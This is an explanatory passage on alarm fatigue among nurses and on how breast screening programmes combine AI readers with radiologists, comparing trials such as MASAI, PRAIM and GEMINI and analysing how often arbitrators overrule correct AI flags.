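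Paine and colleagues found only one other study that related response time to the number of alarms. That study, by Voepel-Lewis and others, reported that nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to reach the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms had no detectable effect on response time. The 12-second difference between the two groups would rarely matter to a patient.

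A larger study by Bonafide and others filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical. Nurses responded to critical alarms in about a minute on average, while half of all alarms went unanswered for more than ten minutes. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses tended to respond faster when they were early in a shift, had a single patient, had less than a year's experience, had already answered an alarm that needed intervention, or heard an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm. It does not list the number of recent needless alarms as a factor. Apart from experience, the listed factors suggest that nurses were tired, busy or judging which alarms could wait.

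If nearly all of the waiting was for alarms that needed no response, a median wait of ten minutes is much less worrying than it looks. But 50 critical alarms are too few to estimate how often nurses miss one, and a hospital would care about even one miss in every few hundred.

The best evidence that extra alarms reduce response comes from a simulator. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 10 nurses and 20 nursing assistants to one of two versions of the same task. They looked after three mannequins, one connected to a monitor, and had other jobs such as calling the pharmacy. With the default settings, the monitor gave 18 alarms, of which 8 needed action. With settings fitted to the patient, it gave 11, including the same 8.

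Participants answered 68.9% of the alarms under the default settings and 86.7% under the fitted ones. They also made fewer errors on the alarms they answered under the fitted settings (2.6% against 9.5%). These percentages include alarms that needed no action, so the extra alarms missed under the default settings may have been mostly unimportant. Still, participants answered more of the default alarms than they would have if they had matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, since only 44% of those alarms needed action.

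### Deaths after missed alarms

In 2010 a patient at an American hospital died after monitors had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal investigators, who took this as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that the fatigue had contributed to the death. But staff would also not remember the alarms if they had missed them through an ordinary lapse of attention, so the inference is weaker than it seems.

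The totals are larger but no easier to interpret. Zhu and colleagues cite the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, for 98 cases of harm related to alarms between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. Shanmugham and colleagues cite the Food and Drug Administration for 566 deaths. Hospitals may fail to report many cases, and Zhu and colleagues mention an estimate that the true number is up to ten times higher.

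A death "related to alarms" may have nothing to do with alarm fatigue. Bråberg and colleagues describe a patient who died after an operation because staff had turned the alarms off and not turned them back on, so they missed the patient's trouble breathing. Another patient died of an unnoticed lack of oxygen while the monitor was off. Staff might leave equipment off because they are tired of the noise, but they might also forget. Lack of skill is another explanation. Sowan and colleagues asked 30 intensive care nurses to carry out 40 routine tasks on a monitor. Only two tasks were completed by all 30, and half the nurses could not deal with a false heart alarm.

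The reports leave little doubt that patients die after staff miss or disable alarms. But nobody knows how many of them would have lived with fewer alarms, or how many other patients are alive because a nurse answered an alarm.

### When more alarms catch fewer problems

Even without knowing the number of deaths, a company or hospital can work out how much fatigue it can tolerate. Suppose the payments system only alerts a clerk, who has to act to stop a payment. One payment in 100 is bad. With its usual cut-off, the system raises 590 alarms in 10,000 payments, 95 of them true. With the stricter cut-off described earlier, it raises 1,757 alarms, 99 of them true. The example rests on four further assumptions:

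- The clerk always stops the fraud after answering a true alarm.
- Alarms look alike, so the clerk is as likely to skip a true one as a false one.
- The clerk answers 87% of alarms with the usual cut-off and 69% with the stricter one. These are the simulator's two response rates, and they probably flatter the stricter cut-off, since it triples the number of alarms while the simulator's default settings added only 7 to 11.
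- A fraud costs $5,000 and answering an alarm costs $10.

With the usual cut-off, the clerk answers 513 alarms and stops about 83 frauds (0.87 × 95). With the stricter one, the clerk answers 1,212 alarms and stops about 68 (0.69 × 99). The stricter cut-off means the company spends about $7,000 more on answering alarms and loses about $72,000 more to fraud, although its system detects more of it.

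The stricter cut-off produces only 4% more true alarms, so it stops more fraud only if the clerk's response rate falls by less than about 4% of its value, from 87% to no lower than 83.5%. In the simulator, the response rate fell by a fifth.

The same calculation shows when the system should raise fewer alarms. A cut-off that detects 90 of the 100 frauds would raise only about 310 alarms. It would stop more fraud than the usual cut-off if the clerk answered more than 92% of those alarms. That is plausible for a clerk with half as many interruptions, but the company would have to measure it.

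A veto has the same weakness. The earlier break-even point of about $9,400 per fraud depends on the clerk catching 80% of the frauds the system misses. But the clerk had to review 9,410 payments to find five frauds, and few people would stay alert through that. If the clerk catches only 40% but still spends as long on each payment and blocks as many good ones, the break-even point doubles to about $18,800. If the clerk instead approves half of the payments unread, the costs also halve and the break-even point stays the same, but the company gets only half the protection it thinks it has.

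### Which remedies work?

A remedy that silences some true alarms has to improve the response to the rest enough to make up for the loss. Most researchers have measured only whether the number of alarms fell. The table includes results that also cover staff or patients. The first four of these come from the eight trials and before-and-after studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed.

| Remedy | Alarms | Staff or patients |
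|---|---|---|
| Oxygen alarm at 85% instead of 90% (randomised trial) | 61% fewer | More episodes of truly low oxygen |
| Wider limits and delays, with every patient monitored | 4 per patient per day afterwards | Fewer rescues and transfers to intensive care |
| Wider limits and regraded alarms in a cardiac unit | Significantly fewer | No increase in adverse events |
| Several changes together on a children's ward | Fewer, without a statistical test | No missed emergencies |
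| Limits fitted to the patient (simulator) | 11 instead of 18 | 87% of alarms dealt with instead of 69% |

The randomised trial is the most worrying result. Nurses probably gave oxygen or woke patients when the alarm sounded at 90%, which kept their oxygen levels from falling further. An alarm that looks needless because the patient recovered may have caused the recovery.

Universal monitoring had the best results for patients, but the hospital changed two things at once, one of which was to monitor patients who had not been monitored before. That alone could explain why fewer needed rescue. Several of the other studies also combined remedies, so Paine and colleagues could not separate the effects of wider limits, delays and fresh electrodes. They call these remedies promising but unproven.

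Delaying alarms reduces their number because most end by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborn babies lasted 30 seconds or less. In the oxygen trial, a 15-second delay would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the recordings, and warned that a delay would mean staff learned later of sudden, severe drops. A delay does little harm when a patient is slowly getting worse but a good deal when the heart has stopped, so a hospital has reason to set it separately for each type of alarm.

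Software can also filter out alarms that other readings contradict. If the heart trace looks chaotic but the blood pressure is steady, for example, the cause is probably a loose wire or a patient brushing their teeth. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes a filter that removed 59.7% of false heart alarms. It kept all the true ones except for ventricular tachycardia, where it removed 9.4%. Nurses would have to raise their response rate to ventricular tachycardia alarms by more than a tenth, say from 69% to over 76%, to answer more true ones than they did without the filter. A hospital could avoid this loss by not filtering those alarms.

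Training has had modest effects. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual and to 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it and either dealing with the cause or telling a doctor.

Some remedies lose few or no true alarms because they correct a mistake in how the monitor works. In San Francisco, only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on, and without it the software could mistake the pacemaker's rhythm for an abnormal one. One patient caused 45% of the checked heart alarms, but one of that patient's wires carried a strong signal that the software could have used. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use every available wire and prompt nurses to adjust the limits for each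 patient. Nurses would also need simpler controls, since half of those Sowan and colleagues tested could not change the lower limit for average blood pressure.

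## How do breast screening programmes combine AI with radiologists?

In most European breast screening programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and other experts settle the doubtful cases. A programme that adds AI has to decide which of these people the AI will replace, assist or check.

### How double reading works

Each reader decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. In the terms of the payments example, the action is sending her home until the next screening round, and an objection from either reader holds it up. In the UK, some centres then arbitrate only the cases on which the readers disagree, and others arbitrate every proposed recall, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). In Germany, one suspicious verdict triggers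 a consensus conference, where both readers discuss the case with a head radiologist.

Arbitration removes many false alarms. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers arbitrate old cases from two London centres, which had screened 45,602 women. At least one of the two original readers had flagged 8.7% of the women without cancer, and 3.5% of these women without cancer were still flagged after arbitration. The arbitrators also cleared some women who had cancer, which lowered sensitivity from 55.7% to 48.0%.

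The two readers' opinions are not always independent. The second reader could see the first reader's decision in four of the five UK screening services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026).

Programmes track their performance with three figures. The recall rate is the share of screened women who come back for more tests, and the cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. The third figure covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. The five services in Kelly and colleagues' study recalled 40 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in 8 of those 40, so four women without cancer had extra tests for every woman with it.

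A higher detection rate is not always a benefit. An extra cancer found at screening might otherwise have caused symptoms before the next round (an interval cancer), been caught at the next round, or never harmed the woman. Finding the last kind is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that screening has improved, but it takes years to measure.

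Measured sensitivity also depends on how long researchers follow women after screening. Google's AI system had a sensitivity of 91.3% when Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers found at the screening, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods therefore can't be compared.

### Ways to add AI

| What the AI does | How its answer counts | Closest rule |
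|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader | As one of two votes, with humans settling disagreements | Arbitration |
| Sorts cases into single or double reading | It sets how many radiologists look, and they decide | Deferral |
| Reads as an extra reader | It can send a case that both readers passed to senior reviewers | Veto on sending the woman home, then arbitration |
| Warns a radiologist who is about to pass a suspicious case | The radiologist can keep or change the verdict | Override |

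Replacing the second radiologist with AI halves the number of first-stage human readings. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD (Dembrower and colleagues, 2023) tested this with real patients. AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

A more cautious version lets the AI replace the second reader only when it agrees with the first reader that the woman doesn't need to be recalled. Otherwise a second human reads the images as usual. The programme then loses a cancer only if the first reader and the AI both miss it and the second reader would have caught it. It also can't find any cancer that two humans would have missed. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, simulated this on 306,839 past UK cases. Detection fell from 8.1 to 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women, a loss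 of about one cancer for every 9,000 women screened. The recall rate fell from 4.4% to 4.1%, and human reading fell by about 40%.

In the Swedish trial MASAI, an AI system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Unlike in ordinary deferral, a radiologist still read every image. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the programme found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading.

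*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen that used AI as an extra reader alongside the normal double reading of 10,889 women's images. The readers did not see the AI's opinion. When the AI would have recalled a woman the readers had cleared, two or three senior readers looked at her images again with the AI's marks. This happened for 1,345 women, about one in eight. The reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found cancer in 106 others.

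An extra reader can add recalls but never remove one, so recalls rose by 11.3% and reading work by 6%. To offset this, de Vries and colleagues simulated combining the extra reader with the cautious form of replacement. Detection would still rise by 10.4%, while recalls would fall by 0.8% and the readers' work by up to 31%. This was the main arrangement of the 17 they assessed. Another found slightly fewer extra cancers but cut recalls by 5.6%, so a centre could choose according to whether it was short of radiologists or of appointments for further tests.

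The German study PRAIM used warnings. Its software, made by the company Vara, tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklists. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until a radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. An alert then marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that the programme would otherwise have missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some.

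### Does AI lead to fewer missed cancers?

MASAI is the only trial so far to have compared interval cancers with and without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Over two years there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

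The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI might have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. There were only 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about eleven times as many women to have an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction of 12%.

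The gain in sensitivity is firmer, but its size is uncertain. Gommers and colleagues' figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of 420 and 355. Random assignment should have made these totals nearly equal, so most of the 65 extra cancers would probably otherwise have come to light more than two years after screening, or never. If all 65 were harmless, the AI group's sensitivity without them would be 77%, only three points above the other group's. If all were dangerous cancers found early, the benefit is larger than the reported seven points, because the other group had such cancers too and its sensitivity figure doesn't count them as missed.

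Some details support the more optimistic reading. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which have begun to spread into surrounding tissue, but not for cancers still confined to where they started. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although the trial was too small to test these differences well.

In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. About 0.6 of the additional cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not left the milk duct and in some women never will. Eisemann and colleagues followed some women for only 200 days, so they could not tell whether earlier detection would reduce interval cancers. The women in GEMINI have not yet completed the three years needed for that comparison either.

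Researchers can avoid the wait by using old mammograms, because they already know which women later developed cancer. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. It flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. But it marked the exact tumour in only 58% of these cases, or about one in seven of all interval cancers, and a radiologist can't act on a flag in the wrong place. No woman had further tests because of the AI, so nobody knows how many of these correctly marked tumours the tests would have confirmed.

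### Why the studies are hard to compare

| | MASAI | PRAIM | GEMINI | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 | 10,889 | 115,973 |
| Comparison | Random assignment | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Each woman had normal double reading first | Old mammograms, with no effect on care |
| What radiologists saw | Risk scores and marks | "Normal" tags, and alerts after their own verdict | AI opinion only after the final decision, if it disagreed | Nothing |
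| Follow-up | 2 years | At least 200 days | Interval cancers not yet known | 39 months |
| Maker's part | Public and charity funding | Vara staff among the authors | Maker's staff among the authors, but shut out of the main analysis | Google staff among the authors |

PRAIM included the most women, but its result depends heavily on a statistical correction. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose their software. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual program, which had better tools for difficult cases, so the comparison group had a larger share of the suspicious examinations.

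The uncorrected figures were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, with recall rates of 4.4% and 3.8%. Eisemann and colleagues discovered the problem during the study and changed their analysis to compare examinations with the same AI tag and the same readers, giving most weight to readers who had used both kinds of software. This raised the gain in detection from 8% to 17.6% and turned the rise in recalls into a slight fall, which could be due to chance.

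They tested the correction in several ways, including an analysis with a pretend intervention, which produced a difference of only 0.8%, as it should. But the correction can't remove every bias. If radiologists also switched programs when an untagged image looked difficult at first glance, the comparison group would still contain harder cases than the AI group.

GEMINI avoids this problem because the same women received both kinds of reading, but it left out many women. A software fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, which also could not read about a tenth of the rest. The workload saving also comes from a simulation, which assumes that readers would behave the same way if the AI had replaced some of their colleagues.

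Kelly and colleagues' best-known figures, detection rates of 9.33 and 7.54 per 1,000, compare the AI alone with the first human reader alone. They don't measure how well the two work together, and the AI would also have recalled more women (6.5% against 5.5%). In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader, detection rose by 17.7%, but only if every arbitration ended in the right decision. In Warren and colleagues' study of the same system, arbitrators rejected enough of the AI's correct flags that the final detection rate was about the same as with two human readers.

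The AI's advantage also varied with the kind of case. At first screenings, it would have recalled 7.1% of women, against 11.8% for the first reader, and it found slightly more cancers. At later screenings, it would have recalled more women than the readers did. By then radiologists can compare the new images with earlier ones, while this AI looked only at the four current images. Under Donahue and colleagues' condition, this kind of difference favours complementarity, provided that the programme gives the AI's opinion more weight at first screenings.

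An AI system's accuracy in one place may not hold in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools results for AI systems working alone and reports an average AUC of about 0.89, with a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new programme. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at 12 London sites in two services without showing anyone its results, using a cut-off set on data from about 2016. In the first two weeks it flagged 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were one likely reason the old cut-off flagged so many women. After the team raised the cut-off, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Had the AI been a live second reader during those two weeks, the arbitrators would have received several times the usual number of disputed cases.

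### Which judge earned the gain?

Screening found more cancers in MASAI's AI group, but the trial can't show whether the AI, the radiologists or the way they shared the work was responsible. The AI changed several things at once by assigning some women's mammograms to one reader instead of two, flagging risky cases for the radiologists and marking where to look.

To find out whether the radiologists improved on the AI, researchers would also have to know how many cancers the AI would find alone at the same recall rate. With the AI's help, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group. If the AI alone would have found 350, the radiologists' decisions reduced the total by 12. If it would have found 300, they increased it by 38. The trial can't show which is true because it measured radiologists alone and radiologists with AI, but not AI alone.

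The radiologists may also have read differently because they knew the AI's result. In PRAIM, they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the "normal" tag and 30 seconds on those without a tag. Some of that difference must come from the images, since the tagged ones were easier. But if the tag makes radiologists hurry, their agreement with the AI is weak evidence that the woman is healthy.

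GEMINI comes closest to an answer, because the readers had reached their final decision before anyone saw the AI's. Without the AI step, 11 women with cancer would not have been recalled. But a second look by experienced readers might have found some of these cancers without the AI, since the senior reviewers had instructions to recall women with subtle signs, and four of the 11 cases had already been through arbitration once. The researchers could have measured this by sending the same reviewers some cases that neither the readers nor the AI had flagged.

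A health service can copy MASAI's method exactly without knowing how much the AI and the radiologists each contributed to the gain, but it needs to know this if it wants to change one part, for example by leaving the lowest-risk mammograms to the AI. PRAIM's results hint at the effect of that change. Among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, and recalls 15% lower. These estimates depend on the same correction as the rest of the study.

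### Results and decisions since mid-2026

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University, whose researchers ran the MASAI trial. The UK's national programme still requires two human readers, and the government has funded a large trial before deciding whether to change that.

The trial, EDITH, began recruiting at the first of 30 sites in November 2026, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out a plan for 660,000 women. Each day at a clinic is randomly assigned to one of three arrangements:

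- Two human experts read every mammogram.
- One human expert reads it first, and AI then takes the place of the second reader.
- AI reads it first, and its risk estimate decides whether one or two experts follow. A case with a very high score always goes to arbitration.

In both AI arrangements, people decide which women to recall. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection.

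EDITH will compare each AI arrangement with standard reading. The researchers will regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They also plan to test the AI systems alone on mammograms from the trial. This could provide the measurement of AI alone that MASAI lacks, although the AI's decisions will be hard to judge for women whom only the AI would have recalled, because they will have had no further tests.

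Human reading is expensive, which affects what a service should want from such a trial. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models 100,000 UK women from the age of 50. Replacing both human readers with AI was the best value for money, and replacing one was also better value than standard reading. Adding AI to two human readers brought the largest health gain, but not enough to justify the cost. The differences in accuracy behind these results are small and may shrink in routine practice.

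Another recent trial used AI to select women for an MRI scan instead of a further reading of their mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on women in Sweden whose mammograms were normal but whom AI had judged to be at high risk. Those who had an extra MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of what the researchers call early detection failure. An MRI scan can show a tumour that no reader could see on the mammogram, so it is less likely than a second reading to miss what the first reading missed.

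Whether AI reduces interval cancers will remain uncertain for some time. If about three women in 1,000 develop an interval cancer within three years, the EDITH trial would have roughly a 60% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12% in either AI group. Recruitment should last about three years, and the last women need more than three years of follow-up, so the results can't be available before late 2032.

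## What happens when radiologists overrule an AI reader?

In most of these arrangements, an AI reader can propose calling a woman back for tests, but people make the decision. If they reject its correct flags, its ability to detect more cancers is wasted.

Warren and colleagues measured how often this happens in their study of old cases from two London centres. They left out about 9% of the 50,000 women, mostly because Google's AI could not read their mammograms. For the rest, they knew whether doctors had diagnosed cancer within 39 months. They compared the two original readers with the first reader paired with the AI.

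Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two of the study's 22 readers reviewed the case together. They saw the mammograms, including any from the previous round, and then the earlier readers' opinions. If the AI was the second reader, they also saw boxes around the areas it had marked as suspicious. They then agreed on whether to recall the woman.

### What arbitration removed

For each arrangement, the table shows the share of cancers flagged and the share of women without cancer correctly sent home. Before arbitration, a flag from either reader counts as a recall.

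| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer sent home | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

If a flag from either reader had been enough, the human reader and the AI would have recalled 44 of the 136 women with interval cancers. After arbitration, only 12 of those women were recalled. The human and the AI flagged 73 more of the interval and next-round cancers than two human readers did, but arbitration cut that lead to 10. Across all cancers, the human and the AI finished 1.2 percentage points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance.

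In return, arbitration spared about 3,900 women without cancer from needless tests. Without it, the human and the AI would have recalled 118 of every 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 32 after arbitration.

Distrust of AI does not explain all of the lost cancers. The 352 cancers found at the original screening were all in women the programme had recalled. When the study's readers arbitrated the same cases with only human opinions to consider, they sent 26 of those women home. A second pair of experts can easily reach a different decision about a real cancer from much the same evidence.

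### The 93 cancers that people dismissed

Arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 between rounds and 52 at the next round. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. About one in 26 of the 2,400 recalls they rejected was for a woman with cancer.

Recalling all 2,400 women would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9.2%. The centres would have recalled about 25 women without cancer for each extra woman with it, compared with about four in the UK services in Kelly and colleagues' study. By the break-even condition, accepting every AI recall makes sense only if finding one of these cancers early is worth at least 25 needless recalls.

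Even that overstates what the AI offered, because it often drew its box in the wrong place. Warren and colleagues knew the exact position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

In the 36 women in the last row, the arbitrators were probably right about the area the AI had marked. Recalling them would have been correct only by coincidence, although further tests might still have found the cancer. If the nine women without a known position followed the same pattern, the AI had located a cancer in about 53 of the 2,400 rejected recalls. A programme would then have to recall about 45 women for each cancer the AI had located.

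The 24 women whose cancer was the only thing marked are the clearest losses. The arbitrators probably dismissed cases like these partly because they could look at earlier mammograms, while the AI used only the current ones. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the AI's opinion. When these women had earlier images, the arbitrators reported that the images changed their decision about two thirds of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that an area that had not changed since the last round may have reassured the arbitrators. Unchanged areas are usually harmless, but some cancers grow slowly.

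Extra boxes may also have distracted the arbitrators. The AI drew an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place on the 93 women's mammograms, compared with 0.52 on those of all women with cancer. A second opinion is often more useful when it comes with a confidence level, but the AI did not display the score it computed for each box. A box that barely passed the cut-off therefore looked the same as one that the AI rated very suspicious.

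Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study. The others had trained with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases with the answers. Of the 21 who completed a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it was unreliable when earlier images existed, and twelve said it was too sensitive to calcium deposits. Warren and colleagues recommend showing the score for each box, building earlier images into the AI's analysis, and telling readers which of its flags turned out to be cancer.

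### Why the arbitration workload grew so unevenly

With AI as the second reader, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, but by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, at another that arbitrates every proposed recall.

Suppose two human readers each flag 50 of 1,000 women, and 30 of the women are flagged by both. The readers disagree about 40 women and flag 70 between them. If an AI replaces the second reader and flags 60 women, only 15 of whom the first reader also flags, the two disagree about 80 women and flag 95 between them. A centre that arbitrates disagreements then has twice as many cases, while one that arbitrates every flag has 36% more.

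At the first kind of centre, the AI adds work in two ways. It flags women whom nobody flagged before, and it fails to confirm flags that a second human would have confirmed. Those cases used to lead straight to a recall, but now they go to arbitration. At the other kind of centre they already went to arbitration, so only the new flags add work. By a rough calculation from Warren and colleagues' figures, the two humans at the first centre agreed in flagging about 750 women, while the human and the AI agreed on only about 360.

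The human readers at the two centres also behaved differently. At least one reader flagged 6.4% of women without cancer at the first centre and 11.2% at the second. Warren and colleagues attribute the difference to the arbitration rules. Readers can flag more freely when they know that colleagues will check every recall. At the second centre, the AI therefore replaced a reader who already sent many cases to arbitration.

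The AI still saved time. Warren and colleagues estimate that it cut reading time by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption to their counts gives a smaller saving, about a third at each centre. The AI saved about 18 readings for every arbitration it added at the first centre and about 40 at the second, so the saving would disappear only if an arbitration took that many times as long as a reading. But arbitration needs two people at once, and a centre short of senior readers may care more about those readers' hours than about total reading time.

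The extra cases could also affect how well people arbitrate. About 93% of the study's arbitrations concerned women without cancer. Nurses and drivers tend to respond less when most alarms are false, and arbitrators may do the same, though Warren and colleagues did not test this.

### Whose flags do radiologists believe?

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI separately read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of them flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. This allows a direct comparison of flags from people and from AI. The table uses figures from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

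| Who flagged the woman | Women | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |

In the discussion, radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged by only one radiologist, but found twice as many cancers among the women flagged by the AI. They also recalled women flagged by two radiologists more often than women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, although 2.5% of the first group had cancer, compared with 25% of the second.

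The recall figures alone don't prove that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags, because a single recall threshold could produce the same figures. Suppose that, after discussion, the radiologists recall any woman who seems to have at least a 2% chance of cancer, whether the AI or a human flagged her. If most AI flags show nothing suspicious on a second look and a few look alarming, the radiologists will recall only the alarming few, and many of those women will have cancer. If most human flags show something ambiguous, the radiologists will recall more of those women, and few will have cancer.

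If the radiologists recalled the most suspicious cases first, the least suspicious woman they recalled was no more likely to have cancer than the average woman they recalled. Their threshold for recall was therefore at most a 3.4% chance of cancer for women flagged by one radiologist and 2.5% for those flagged by two. For women flagged only by the AI, the limit is much looser, at 22%.

To settle the question, researchers need to count the cancers among the women sent home after the discussion. The radiologists would have had to recall about 180 more of the women flagged only by the AI to match the recall rate for women flagged by one radiologist. If more than about six of those 180 had cancer, the AI's flags faced a higher bar than the radiologists' did. Missed cancers are eventually diagnosed, whereas no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers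 planned to count the missed cancers once enough time had passed. They also acknowledged that the AI may have flagged subtler signs, which radiologists would find harder to confirm.

The count has to include women flagged only by radiologists, because consensus discussions miss cancers among them too. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that radiologists in a Swiss programme had discussed 26.1% of interval cancer cases at the previous screening. They had ordered more tests for about half of those women without finding the cancer, and had sent the others home.

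The AI's advantage was smaller when ScreenTrustCAD counted only invasive cancers. Among women recalled because only the AI had flagged them, 22% had cancer and 13% had invasive cancer, compared with 3.4% and 3.1% of those flagged by only one radiologist. The AI's rate was therefore about four times as high for invasive cancer, compared with about six times for all cancers. About eight of the 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged were in situ, compared with one of the nine that only one radiologist had flagged. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman.

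*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, gives some idea of what happens when radiologists accept the AI's flags more readily. The study added an AI to the normal double reading of mammograms from 15,356 women. Cases sent to consensus discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264. Of the 861 women whom only the AI had flagged, the radiologists recalled 149 (17%), and 10 had cancer.

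| | ScreenTrustCAD | Lehnen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only flags that led to a recall | 4.6% | 17% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 6.7% |
| Cancers found per 100 AI-only flags | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The German radiologists recalled almost four times as large a share of the AI's flags as the Swedish radiologists did, but found nearly the same number of cancers per flag. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI systems and cancer was more common among the German women. Still, it suggests that the Swedish radiologists were not dismissing many cancers that further tests could have confirmed immediately. Warren and colleagues' 93 cases are compatible with this, since most of those cancers were found one to three years later and may have been too small to confirm at first.

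In PRAIM, the radiologists accepted about half of the AI's alerts. Eisemann and colleagues report that this led to 541 recalls, and 38% of those women had cancer. Follow-up was too short to show how many cancers the radiologists missed by rejecting the other 1,156 alerts.

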